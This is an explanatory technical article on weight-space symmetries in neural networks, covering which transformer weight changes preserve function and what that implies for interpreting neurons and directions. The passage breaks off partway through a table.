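# Weight-space symmetries and what they imply about the meaning of a neuron or direction

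## What is a weight-space symmetry, and why does it matter for interpreting a network?

A weight-space symmetry is a change to a neural network's weights that leaves the network's output the same on every input. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. They determine which function the network computes, but many different settings of the weights produce exactly the same function.

This redundancy matters for interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a trained network. Researchers assign meanings to parts of the network, such as a neuron that stands for the colour blue, or a direction in the space of internal states that stands for refusing a request. A symmetry can change those parts without changing the network's behaviour. If "neuron 12 detects blue" is true of one weight setting but false of another that computes the same function, it is unclear what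 the claim describes.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current interpretability research is on the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its coordinates. The network's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input.

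Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the vector at each token position as a running sum, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer then reads the stream through a matrix multiplication, computes something, and adds the result back in. A standard layer does this twice:

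$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

The attention part moves information between positions. It has several heads that run in parallel, and their outputs add up. Each head has four weight matrices. Three turn the stream at each position into a query, a key and a value, which are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. At each position, the head takes the dot product of the query with the key at that position and at each earlier one. It converts these scores into proportions that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. The fourth matrix maps that average back into the stream.

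The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $W_1$ maps the stream into a wider hidden layer, typically with four times as many coordinates, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. The simplest common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one coordinate of this hidden layer after the nonlinearity. Its incoming weights are a row of $W_1$, and its outgoing weights are a column of $W_2$, which it adds to the stream when active.

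Most transformers normalize the stream before each layer uses it, which scales the vector to a standard size. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations because, apart from a scale factor that varies with the input, it is a fixed map that can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Without normalization, the stream is purely additive, and they note that one could rotate it and every matrix that interacts with it without changing what the model does.

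### What researchers mean by "meaningful"

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, gives the example of a neuron for blue. Its activation is large when the current token is the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and forcing the activation up or down pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. The review uses the same predictive and causal tests to define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression.

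Individual neurons are sometimes useful units for explaining a model's behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. In questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, they found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as city to state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active for several concepts that seem unrelated. This is the main reason researchers also look for directions, which are vectors in activation space that need not line up with any one coordinate. Researchers can use a direction to measure a concept by projecting the activations onto it (a reading direction, or probe), or to induce a concept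 by adding it to the activations (a writing direction, or steering vector).

The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last but admit it is slightly circular.

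The predictive test is weak on its own, as an early example shows. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images of handwritten digits that most strongly activate a single hidden unit with those that score highest along a random direction. Both sets shared recognisable traits, such as a loop at the lower left, and the paper concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting the layer. It did not intervene on the directions to test whether the network used them. The result is as much a reason to doubt the method as to doubt single units, since a person looking at a handful of top-scoring images can find a theme in almost anything.

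Neither test covers what happens to the neuron or direction when the weights change but the function stays the same. Two small networks show what can happen.

### Two neurons, three weight settings

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

$$y = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

One neuron computes the first input minus the second, and the other computes their sum. On the input (3, 2), the activations are 1 and 5, so the output is 3 × 1 − 5 = −2. On (2, 3), the difference is negative, so ReLU turns it into 0 and the output is 3 × 0 − 5 = −5.

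We can list the neurons in the other order, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights with it. Or, starting from the original network, we can double the excess neuron's incoming weights and halve its outgoing weight.

| Weight setting | Neuron 1: incoming, outgoing | Neuron 2: incoming, outgoing | Activations on (3, 2) | Output on (3, 2) | Output on (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1), 3 | (1, 1), −1 | 1, 5 | 3·1 − 1·5 = −2 | 3·0 − 1·5 = −5 |
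| Swapped | (1, 1), −1 | (1, −1), 3 | 5, 1 | −1·5 + 3·1 = −2 | −1·5 + 3·0 = −5 |
| Rescaled | (2, −2), 1.5 | (1, 1), −1 | 2, 5 | 1.5·2 − 1·5 = −2 | 1.5·0 − 1·5 = −5 |

The outputs also agree on every other input. Swapping neurons only changes the order of the terms in a sum. Rescaling works because ReLU(2*z*) = 2 ReLU(*z*), and the same holds for any positive factor. It fails for negative factors because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Visualization of Permutation Symmetry*, Jacobson (2024) derives the swap for deeper networks by inserting a permutation matrix and its inverse between layers. The two matrices cancel, so the output stays the same even though the new weights are a different point in weight space.

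Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, state the general definition. If $f(\theta, x)$ is the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, a transformation $g$ of the weights is a symmetry when

$$f(g \cdot \theta, x) = f(\theta, x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and every } x.$$

Their survey also covers looser notions of symmetry, such as changes that preserve only the training loss or the output on some of the data. Under the strict definition, the two weight settings cannot be distinguished by any experiment on inputs and outputs alone.

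The orbit of a network under a family of symmetries is the set of weight settings that those symmetries can turn it into. If the family consists of swaps and positive rescalings, the toy network's orbit has two separate pieces, one for each order of the neurons, and two scale factors vary freely within each piece. Orbits grow quickly with width because the number of possible orders does, reaching 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

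### Rotating a linear layer

Without a nonlinearity there is much more freedom. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, consider the two-layer linear network $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$. Rotate the hidden layer with a matrix $R$, undo the rotation in the next layer, and the two cancel:

$$W_2 R^{-1} R\, W_1 x = W_2 W_1 x$$

Suppose that the hidden layer has two coordinates, that coordinate 1 holds "plural" and coordinate 2 holds "past tense", and that the next layer computes 5 times the first plus 10 times the second. A plural noun produces the hidden state (5, 0) and the output 25. A past-tense verb produces (0, 5) and the output 50. Now apply the rotation

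$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The plural noun now produces (3, −4) and the past-tense verb (4, 3). To compensate, the next layer's weights change from (5, 10) to (11, 2). The outputs are 11·3 − 2·4 = 25 and 11·4 + 2·3 = 50, as before.

Before the rotation, coordinate 1 held only "plural". It now holds 0.6 of "plural" plus 0.8 of "past tense", and a quarter turn would have made it hold "past tense" alone. A researcher who examined each coordinate separately would report two clean concepts in the original network but two polysemantic coordinates in the rotated one.

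The statistician Cosma Shalizi draws a sceptical conclusion from this in the notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023). Unit 37 of some network may represent a particular grandmother's face, but if there are equivalent networks in which no single unit does, then finding the face in one unit is luck, a result of where the optimizer happened to start. Shalizi makes the argument conditional on real networks having this rotational freedom, and notes that nonlinearities complicate matters. In the ReLU example, the available symmetries only reorder and rescale the neurons, so every resulting network still has one neuron for the excess and one for the total. The objection therefore applies fully to single coordinates of a linear layer, but much less to neurons. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other axes.

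### Invariant, covariant, coordinate-dependent

A symmetry of the weights usually changes the activations too. This is a change of coordinates, in which different numbers describe the same internal state. Some papers call it a "gauge transformation", a term from physics. Quantities can behave in three ways under this change.

A quantity is invariant under a symmetry if applying the symmetry doesn't change its value. The network's output is invariant by definition, and some internal quantities are too. For example, on the input (3, 2), the excess neuron contributes 3 to the output in both the original network (1 × 3) and the rescaled one (2 × 1.5). A quantity can be invariant under one family of symmetries but not another. The length of the plural noun's hidden state is 5 before and after the rotation, but stretching a coordinate would change it.

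A covariant quantity changes with the coordinates so that it still describes the same object. In the linear example, the direction for "plural" is (1, 0) before the rotation and (0.6, −0.8) after it, but it functions identically in the rotated coordinates. Used as a reading direction, the new vector gives 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5 on the plural noun and 0.6·4 − 0.8·3 = 0 on the past-tense verb, the same values the old vector gave on the old states. Used as a writing direction, it raises the output by 11·0.6 − 2·0.8 = 5, the same amount as before.

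A coordinate-dependent statement can be true for one weight setting and false for another that computes the same function. For example, "Coordinate 1 is zero on past-tense verbs" is true before the rotation but false after it. Swapping the neurons likewise makes "Neuron 1 computes the excess" false.

Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, state the first two definitions compactly. For a symmetry $T$ of the weights $w$, a quantity $\phi$ is invariant if $\phi(T(w)) = \phi(w)$. It is covariant (they call this "equivariant") if $\phi(T(w)) = \rho_T(\phi(w))$ for some known rule $\rho_T$. This known rule distinguishes a covariant quantity from a coordinate-dependent one, and it lets a researcher translate a finding from one weight setting to the other without losing anything.

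Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, writes a coordinate change as $h \mapsto Dh$, where $D$ is any invertible matrix. The feature directions $F$, the vectors that add up to the hidden state, then become $DF$, and the weights $W$ that read the state become $WD^{-1}$. Writing directions (in $F$) and reading directions (in $W$) therefore generally change differently. For example, if $D$ doubles a coordinate, the matching entry doubles in a writing direction and halves in a reading direction. A rotation turns both the same way, which makes the difference easy to miss.

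So a direction is not an artifact just because it changes with the coordinates. When a cartographer redraws a map's grid, a village gets a new grid reference but stays in the same place.

"Coordinate 7 is special" is a riskier kind of claim, because it names an axis. If it means only that activations vary a great deal along the direction that happens to be axis 7, it remains true of that direction after a rotation. But a rotation invalidates the claim that a concept lies on an axis at all, unless something in the architecture or training picked out that axis. This can happen even in the residual stream, where theory suggests that no axis should matter. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some axes do matter in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to the Adam optimizer.

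This kind of mistake also occurs in practical measurements. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, examined a procedure that counts the main components in a language model's activations for a passage of text by comparing the activations with copies whose coordinates have each been shuffled separately. In one controlled comparison, coordinate changes that preserved the model's function altered the count for 1,141 of 1,200 passages, but rerunning the procedure with a different random seed changed none of the 1,200 matching decisions based on the count. Because the procedure shuffles the activations axis by axis, the count depends on the choice of axes and is not a fact about the model alone.

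### Function, implementation or notation

Keeping only what the function fixes would discard much of what interpretability researchers want to know. Suppose we give the ReLU network a third neuron. In version A, this neuron has an outgoing weight of zero, so it does not affect the output. In version B, it is a second copy of the total neuron, and each copy has an outgoing weight of −½ instead of −1. On (3, 2), version B gives 3 − 2.5 − 2.5 = −2, the same as version A, and the two versions agree on every other input. But swapping and rescaling neurons cannot turn one version into the other. Zhao and colleagues note that ReLU networks can have such "hidden symmetries", which permutations and rescalings do not capture.

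"Exactly one neuron contributes the total" is true of version A and of every network you can get from it by swaps and rescalings, but false of version B, which computes the same function. The claim therefore describes how this particular network computes the function, rather than the function itself or the notation. "The output on (3, 2) is −2" describes the function. In "Neuron 1 computes the excess", the number 1 reflects only the order in which someone listed the neurons.

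A claim about a neuron or a direction may describe the network's function, its implementation, or only one of many equivalent ways to write down its weights. Which of these it describes can depend on the part of the network. For example, "a single coordinate holds this concept" is only notation in a linear layer, because a rotation can undo it. In a ReLU layer the same claim is a fact about the implementation, since the symmetries there are swaps and rescalings, which cannot undo it. A transformer contains both kinds of space, so each claim has to be checked against the space it concerns.

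## Which changes to a transformer's weights leave its function exactly the same?

Nearly all the exact symmetries of a transformer come from changing weight matrices in ways that cancel out. One matrix produces an internal vector in new coordinates, and whichever matrix uses that vector next converts it back. Any invertible change of coordinates cancels if nothing happens to the vector in between, but most don't if the vector first goes through a nonlinearity, a normalization or a rotation that depends on the token's position.

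### The MLP

In a standard MLP, $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, the nonlinearity $\sigma$ sits between the two matrices. A permutation matrix $P$, which only shuffles coordinates, passes through any $\sigma$ that treats all coordinates alike:

$$W_1 \to P W_1, \qquad b_1 \to P b_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2 P^\top$$

Zhao and colleagues trace this symmetry to work by Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

Rescaling asks more of the nonlinearity. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, one for each neuron:

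$$W_1 \to D W_1, \qquad b_1 \to D b_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2 D^{-1}$$

The changes cancel only if $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$ for every positive $c$. ReLU has this property, but GELU, the smooth variant of ReLU that GPT-2 uses, doesn't. GELU(1) is about 0.84, while GELU(2) is about 1.95, more than twice as much. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists the ReLU rescaling as exact and excludes the GELU one. The neurons in a GELU layer can therefore be reordered, but not rescaled, without changing the layer's function.

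Llama and many other recent models use a gated layer called SwiGLU, which has three matrices:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}} h) \odot W_{\text{up}} h\big)$$

SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so the gate controls how much of the "up" vector gets through. A neuron is now one coordinate of this product. Since no nonlinearity acts on the up vector, its scale is free:

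$$W_{\text{up}} \to D W_{\text{up}}, \qquad W_{\text{down}} \to W_{\text{down}} D^{-1}, \qquad W_{\text{gate}} \to W_{\text{gate}}$$

The diagonal entries of $D$ can be any nonzero numbers here, including negative ones, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out. If the layer has biases, only the up bias scales with the weights, according to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026). Reordering the neurons also leaves the function unchanged, as long as the rows of the gate and up matrices and the columns of the down matrix are reordered in the same way. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) gives the general rule for gated layers.

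The negative factors affect how we interpret activations. Suppose that a SwiGLU neuron has an activation of 4 on French text. If we flip the sign of its up weights and its outgoing weights, the activation becomes −4, but the neuron adds exactly the same vector to the residual stream. Both the sign and the size in "strongly positive on French" are therefore arbitrary in a SwiGLU layer. In a ReLU layer, the sign is a fact about the implementation, but the size is still arbitrary. Arbitrary sizes also undermine comparisons such as "neuron 12 is more active than neuron 40", unless the researcher multiplies each activation by the length of the neuron's outgoing vector, because no rescaling changes the magnitude of that product.

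None of these layers allows a general rotation of its neurons, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately.

### Queries and keys

The score for the query at position $m$ and the key at position $n$ is

$$(W_Q h_m)^\top (W_K h_n) = h_m^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, h_n$$

Nothing comes between the two matrices, so any invertible matrix $S$ cancels:

$$W_Q \to S W_Q, \qquad W_K \to S^{-\top} W_K$$

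where $S^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that query and key biases have to change by the same rule. With vectors of 128 numbers, $S$ has 16,384 free entries per head. A single coordinate of the query means nothing on its own, since $S$ can mix it with all the others.

Morrow also describes how the key bias can take any value without changing the transformer's function, even if no other weights change to compensate. The bias adds the same amount to a given query's score with every key. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of the softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions.

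Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Llama and Qwen use, removes most of this freedom. It is a way of telling the model how far apart two tokens are. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. The score becomes

$$h_m^\top\, W_Q^\top R_{n-m} W_K\, h_n$$

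where $R_{n-m}$ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. Now $S$ cancels only if it commutes with this rotation, meaning that the order of the two makes no difference, and it must do so at every distance.

The table uses a head with a single pair of coordinates, where the query is (2, 1) and the key is (3, 1). It compares two choices of $S$ in two cases, with no relative rotation and at a distance where RoPE rotates the key by a quarter turn.

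| $S$ | New query | New key | Score, no rotation | Score, quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 | 1 |
| $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, invertible | (5, 1) | (1.5, −0.5) | 7 | 4 |
| $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, a rotation times √2 | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | 7 | 1 |

The general matrix preserves the score only when RoPE applies no rotation. The rotation with scaling preserves it with or without RoPE's rotation, because turning by 45 degrees and then 90 gives the same result as turning by 90 and then 45.

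Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, write the surviving matrices as blocks along the diagonal, one for each plane:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a_i & -b_i \\ b_i & a_i \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (a_i, b_i) \neq (0, 0)$$

With rotary position embeddings, the compensating changes to a head's query and key weights can only rotate and scale each two-dimensional plane separately. Changes that mix planes alter the function because the planes rotate at different speeds. This leaves two free numbers per plane, or 128 for a head of size 128, instead of 16,384. The key bias also starts to matter, since its contribution now varies with the key's position.

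Some papers count only the rotations within planes and leave out the scalings, although the scalings also preserve the function exactly. *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) omits them because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changes when the matrices are rescaled but not when they are rotated. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) also works with rotations only, and tests what happens when an optimizer is designed for the wrong symmetry. On a small rotary transformer, an optimizer matched to the plane-by-plane rotations reached a final accuracy of 0.977, against 0.955 for one designed for arbitrary rotations of the whole head. That is a small gap on one task, though the spread between random seeds also halved.

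RoPE gives queries and keys a privileged set of planes, so a researcher can say that a head matches tokens mainly through its slowest-turning pair of coordinates, and no symmetry inside the head will make that false. These symmetries can, however, falsify a claim about only one coordinate of the pair.

### Values, outputs and heads

Between the value matrix and the output matrix, a head only takes a weighted average over positions. If every value vector is multiplied by the same matrix, so is their average, and any invertible $T$ cancels:

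$$W_V \to T W_V, \qquad W_O \to W_O T^{-1}$$

RoPE doesn't change the value vectors, so this freedom is the same with or without it, and in both cases no single coordinate of a value vector has meaning on its own. The attention proportions sum to one, so a value bias passes through the average unchanged and adds a constant to the head's output. Morrow notes that training can determine only the sum of these constants and the output bias, not each term separately.

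An attention layer sums the outputs of its heads, so we can also reorder the heads without changing the function, as long as each head's four matrices stay together.

Grouped-query attention ties some of these choices together. To save memory, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Llama-2-70B, for example, has 64 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values. For every query head $i$ in group $g$, the allowed changes are

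$$W_Q^{(i)} \to S_g W_Q^{(i)}, \qquad W_K^{(g)} \to S_g^{-\top} W_K^{(g)}$$

$$W_V^{(g)} \to T_g W_V^{(g)}, \qquad W_O^{(i)} \to W_O^{(i)} T_g^{-1}$$

All eight query heads in a group must use the same $S_g$ and the same $T_g$, because the group has only one key matrix and one value matrix to compensate. Grouping also restricts how heads can be reordered. Whole groups can swap places, and so can query heads within a group, but a query head cannot move to another group without its keys and values.

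### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream connects all the layers, so a change to its coordinates requires a matching change to every matrix that reads from or writes to it. The change of coordinates can be any full-rank matrix only if the stream has no normalization, a condition that some discussions omit.

Llama and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $g_i$:

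$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\text{rms}(h)}, \qquad \text{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}$$

We can move the gains out of the way by multiplying them into the matrices that read the normalized vector, replacing $W$ with $W\,\text{diag}(g)$ and setting every gain to one. What remains only depends on the vector's length. A rotation $Q$ preserves length, so the normalized vector simply rotates along with the stream, and the weights can compensate:

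$$W_{\text{read}} \to W_{\text{read}}\, Q^\top, \qquad W_{\text{write}} \to Q\, W_{\text{write}}$$

The reading matrices are the query, key and value matrices, the first matrices of each MLP, and the final matrix that scores the next token. The writing matrices are the token embedding, the attention output matrices and the last matrix of each MLP. Reflections also work, since they preserve length.

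Stretching the residual stream along one coordinate changes the function, even if the next matrix reverses the stretch, because the stream is normalized in between. Suppose the stream is two-dimensional and, for simplicity, normalization makes each vector's length 1. The vector (3, 4) then becomes (0.6, 0.8). If we double the first coordinate of the stream, the vector becomes (6, 4), which normalizes to about (0.83, 0.55). When the next matrix halves the first coordinate, the result is (0.42, 0.55), which has the right direction but only 69% of the right length. For the vector (0, 5), the same procedure gives (0, 1), which is exactly right. The error depends on the input, so no fixed change to the weights can correct it.

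The same argument rules out every matrix that changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors. Only rotations and reflections remain, possibly multiplied by a single number. Normalization cancels that number, except for the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

LayerNorm, the older method that GPT-2 uses, subtracts the average of the coordinates from each coordinate, then divides by their standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes the vector's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). For example, (1, 1) becomes (0, 0). If we first rotate the stream by 45 degrees, (1, 1) becomes (0, 1.41), and subtracting the average leaves (−0.71, 0.71), so the rotated network keeps a component that the original removes.

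The rotation must therefore leave the all-ones direction fixed. Van Nierop (2024) derives this in *Transformer models are gauge invariant* and concludes that a stream with $d$ coordinates has the rotations of a space with $d - 1$. In GPT-2, whose stream has 768 coordinates, this removes only 767 of 294,528 free dimensions. But the architecture still singles out one direction of the stream, which is not a coordinate axis.

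LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the stream's coordinates before each layer reads them, so a layer can add the same number to every coordinate with no effect. We can therefore remove the average from everything the layers write. LayerNorm then does the same thing as RMSNorm, and if we replace it with RMSNorm, all rotations become available as symmetries. The result is strictly a different architecture, which is why Tran and colleagues describe the rotation symmetry as exact for RMSNorm but dependent on a rewrite for LayerNorm.

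In all these cases, the same rotation has to apply throughout the model, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream it receives, and the sum only makes sense if both are in the same coordinates. Van Nierop points out that an extra matrix on each skip connection would allow each layer to use different coordinates, but ordinary transformers don't have such matrices.

### Gains and tied embeddings

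Moving the normalization gains into the next matrix leaves the function unchanged. More generally, we can multiply gain $i$ by any nonzero number if we divide the matching column of every matrix that reads the normalized vector by the same number. But rotating the residual stream while leaving the gains in place changes the function if the rotation mixes coordinates with unequal gains, because those gains then multiply mixtures of the old coordinates. If all the gains differ, the function stays the same only under reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, with each gain moving with its coordinate.

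Each normalization's gain can usually be folded into the weights that follow it before the stream is rotated. This folding can fail when a model ties its embeddings, which means that it uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score the next one, as GPT-2 does. Tying alone is compatible with rotation, since rotating each token's vector suits both uses. But the final normalization's gain would have to be folded into the matrix for scoring and not for embedding, which is impossible when both use the same matrix. A tied RMSNorm model whose final gains all differ therefore has no continuous rotations of its stream, only reorderings and sign flips.

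Storing the matrix twice restores the rotations without changing the function the network computes, so the restriction is easy to avoid in practice. Still, a tied model's architecture does not strictly treat all axes of the residual stream alike. Van Nierop's derivation avoids the issue because its equations have no separate gains and it rotates the token vectors directly instead of the matrix that produces them.

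### How much freedom one model has

Llama-2-70B, whose head sizes Morrow uses as an example, has 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 coordinates and heads of size 128. It uses both RoPE and grouped queries. The table shows how many numbers can vary continuously in its attention layers, and how many could without either feature.

| Attention | Query–key, per layer | Value–output, per layer | Total, 80 layers |
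|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 64 × 128² = 1,048,576 | 64 × 128² = 1,048,576 | 167,772,160 |
| RoPE only | 64 × 128 = 8,192 | 64 × 128² = 1,048,576 | 84,541,440 |
| Grouped queries only | 8 × 128² = 131,072 | 8 × 128² = 131,072 | 20,971,520 |
| Both (the actual model) | 8 × 128 = 1,024 | 8 × 128² = 131,072 | 10,567,680 |

Morrow gives a query–key figure of 131,072 for this model, but that figure accounts only for grouped queries. Morrow's own rule for the combination, the number of groups times the head size, gives 1,024.

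Outside attention, rotations of the stream contribute ½ × 8,192 × 8,191 = 33,550,336 dimensions. Each layer has 28,672 SwiGLU neurons with one free scale each, which adds 2,293,760 across all layers. The gains of the 161 normalizations add 1,318,912. Including attention, the total is 47,730,688.

That is about 0.07% of the model's 69 billion parameters. This percentage understates how much the symmetries matter for interpretation, because a single rotation can change what every coordinate of the residual stream contains, in every layer at once. Of the total freedom, 70% lies in the residual stream, where much interpretability research looks for directions. Without RoPE and grouped queries, attention would account for most of it.

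Reordering adds no dimensions to the set of equivalent weights, but it multiplies the number of separate copies. The neurons of one MLP layer alone can be ordered in 28,672! ways, a number with more than 115,000 digits.

Published totals differ because they include different symmetries. Van Nierop's formula gives 1,473,409 for the smallest GPT-2, with 1,179,648 from attention and 293,761 from rotating the stream. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reports over 1.1 million for a 110-million-parameter transformer, which is close to the attention term alone. Van Nierop also lists 201 million for the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, but the formula doesn't account for RoPE. The model's attention sizes match the table's "RoPE only" row, so its attention term should be 84.5 million instead of 167.8 million.

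### Is the list complete?

It is easy to check that a given change preserves the function, but much harder to prove that no others do. Zhao and colleagues call a family of symmetries complete if it connects any two weight settings that compute the same function.

The oldest results of this kind concern networks that use tanh, an S-shaped nonlinearity with tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). We can flip the signs of all of a tanh neuron's incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's function, but we can't rescale them. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, they differ only by sign flips and the order of their hidden neurons. The theorem excludes networks with redundant neurons, such as a neuron with no outgoing weight or two neurons that duplicate each other. Zhao and colleagues list similar theorems for several other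 smooth nonlinearities.

ReLU is harder, because it can hide symmetries even in networks with no neuron to spare. These two networks, each with one input and two neurons, compute the same function:

$$2 + \text{ReLU}(x - 1) + \text{ReLU}(-x - 1) \;=\; \text{ReLU}(1 - x) + \text{ReLU}(1 + x)$$

Both sides equal 2 at $x = 0$ and 4 at $x = 3$. At $x = 0$, both neurons on the left are inactive, while both on the right are active. A researcher studying the left network would report two detectors for extreme inputs. In the right network, each neuron is active over more than half the number line, including the whole middle. Reordering the neurons or rescaling them by positive factors cannot turn one network into the other.

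This example works only because the slopes of the two neurons sum to exactly zero, and a small random change to the weights would break it. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Petzka and colleagues that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have extra symmetries only in degenerate cases. The guarantees for deeper networks are weaker. If the layers never get wider from input to output, or if all of them are wider than the input, then a positive share of weight settings has no hidden symmetries, but not necessarily nearly all of them. In experiments by Grigsby and colleagues (2023), hidden symmetries became rarer as layers got wider and more common as networks got deeper.

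The results for attention are cleaner. Tran and colleagues prove that if two multi-head attention layers with RoPE give the same output on every sequence of vectors, they have the same number of heads and their weights differ only by the symmetries described above: reordering heads, rotating and scaling the query–key planes, and applying any invertible matrix between value and output. Some of the same researchers had earlier proved the same for attention without RoPE, where any invertible matrix between query and key replaces the rotations and scalings.

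The proof depends on showing that different heads cannot cancel each other. Suppose the outputs of several heads, no two of which score tokens the same way, always sum to zero. Multiplying through by the softmax denominators turns this sum into a combination of exponentials, which is zero everywhere only if each head's value–output product is zero.

The theorem assumes that all four matrices in each head have full rank, that no head's query–key product is zero at any distance, and that no two heads score tokens identically. If two heads attended identically, only the sum of their value–output products would matter, so we could change one product and offset the change in the other without altering the function. If a value matrix lacked full rank, the head's value vectors would not span their space, so we could change how the output matrix acts on the missing directions without affecting the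 output. Randomly chosen weights meet the conditions with probability one, but trained weights are not random, and heads that nearly duplicate each other would come close to violating the conditions.

Wang and Wang derive the same two families of symmetries differently, assuming full rank and a condition they call head-wise attention controllability. In their tests on pretrained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, valid transformations preserved the output to machine precision and invalid ones caused large errors. These tests confirm that the listed symmetries work and that some other transformations fail, but only the proof can rule out untested transformations.

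Neither result settles the question for a whole transformer. Wang and Wang describe the symmetries of the full model as a product of separate families, one for each layer. This leaves out rotations of the residual stream, which must be the same in every layer. The theorem of Tran and colleagues compares attention layers on all sequences of vectors, but a layer inside a model only receives normalized vectors that the earlier layers can produce. Two layers could agree on all of those inputs but differ on others. Tran and colleagues say they know of no complete characterization across the layers of a deep model. The 47.7 million dimensions for Llama-2-70B are therefore a lower bound.

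## Why can a hidden neuron be singled out when a rotated mixture of neurons cannot?

Rotating an MLP's hidden layer before the nonlinearity mixes the neurons' values, so the nonlinearity acts on different numbers, and in general no later matrix can recover its original output. If the neurons are only reordered, a later matrix can recover that output by putting them back in order.

### Which changes pass through a nonlinearity

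Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, give the general condition. A matrix $A$ applied just before the nonlinearity $\sigma$ does no harm if some invertible matrix $B$ has the same effect just after it:

$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for every } z$$

The next layer can then undo the change by multiplying its weights by $B^{-1}$. Which matrices qualify depends on the shape of the nonlinearity.

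| Nonlinearity, applied to each coordinate | Matrices $A$ that pass through | Matching $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | Any invertible matrix | $A$ |
| ReLU, or leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them | Reorderings and positive rescalings | $A$ |
| Sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 | Reorderings | $A$ |
| Gaussian bump, $e^{-x^2/2}$ up to a constant | Reorderings and sign flips | $A$ without its minus signs |
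| A power, $x^d$ | Reorderings and nonzero rescalings | $A$ with each entry raised to the power $d$ |

Only the linear layer allows rotations that mix coordinates. We can see how such a rotation fails in the earlier two-neuron network, $y = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. On the input (0, −1), the excess $x_1 - x_2$ is 1 and the total $x_1 + x_2$ is −1. ReLU turns this pair into (1, 0), and the output is 3. The table shows what happens if we change the pair before it reaches ReLU. The rotation matrix used there has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

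| Change | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Can the next layer recover (1, 0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | Nothing to recover |
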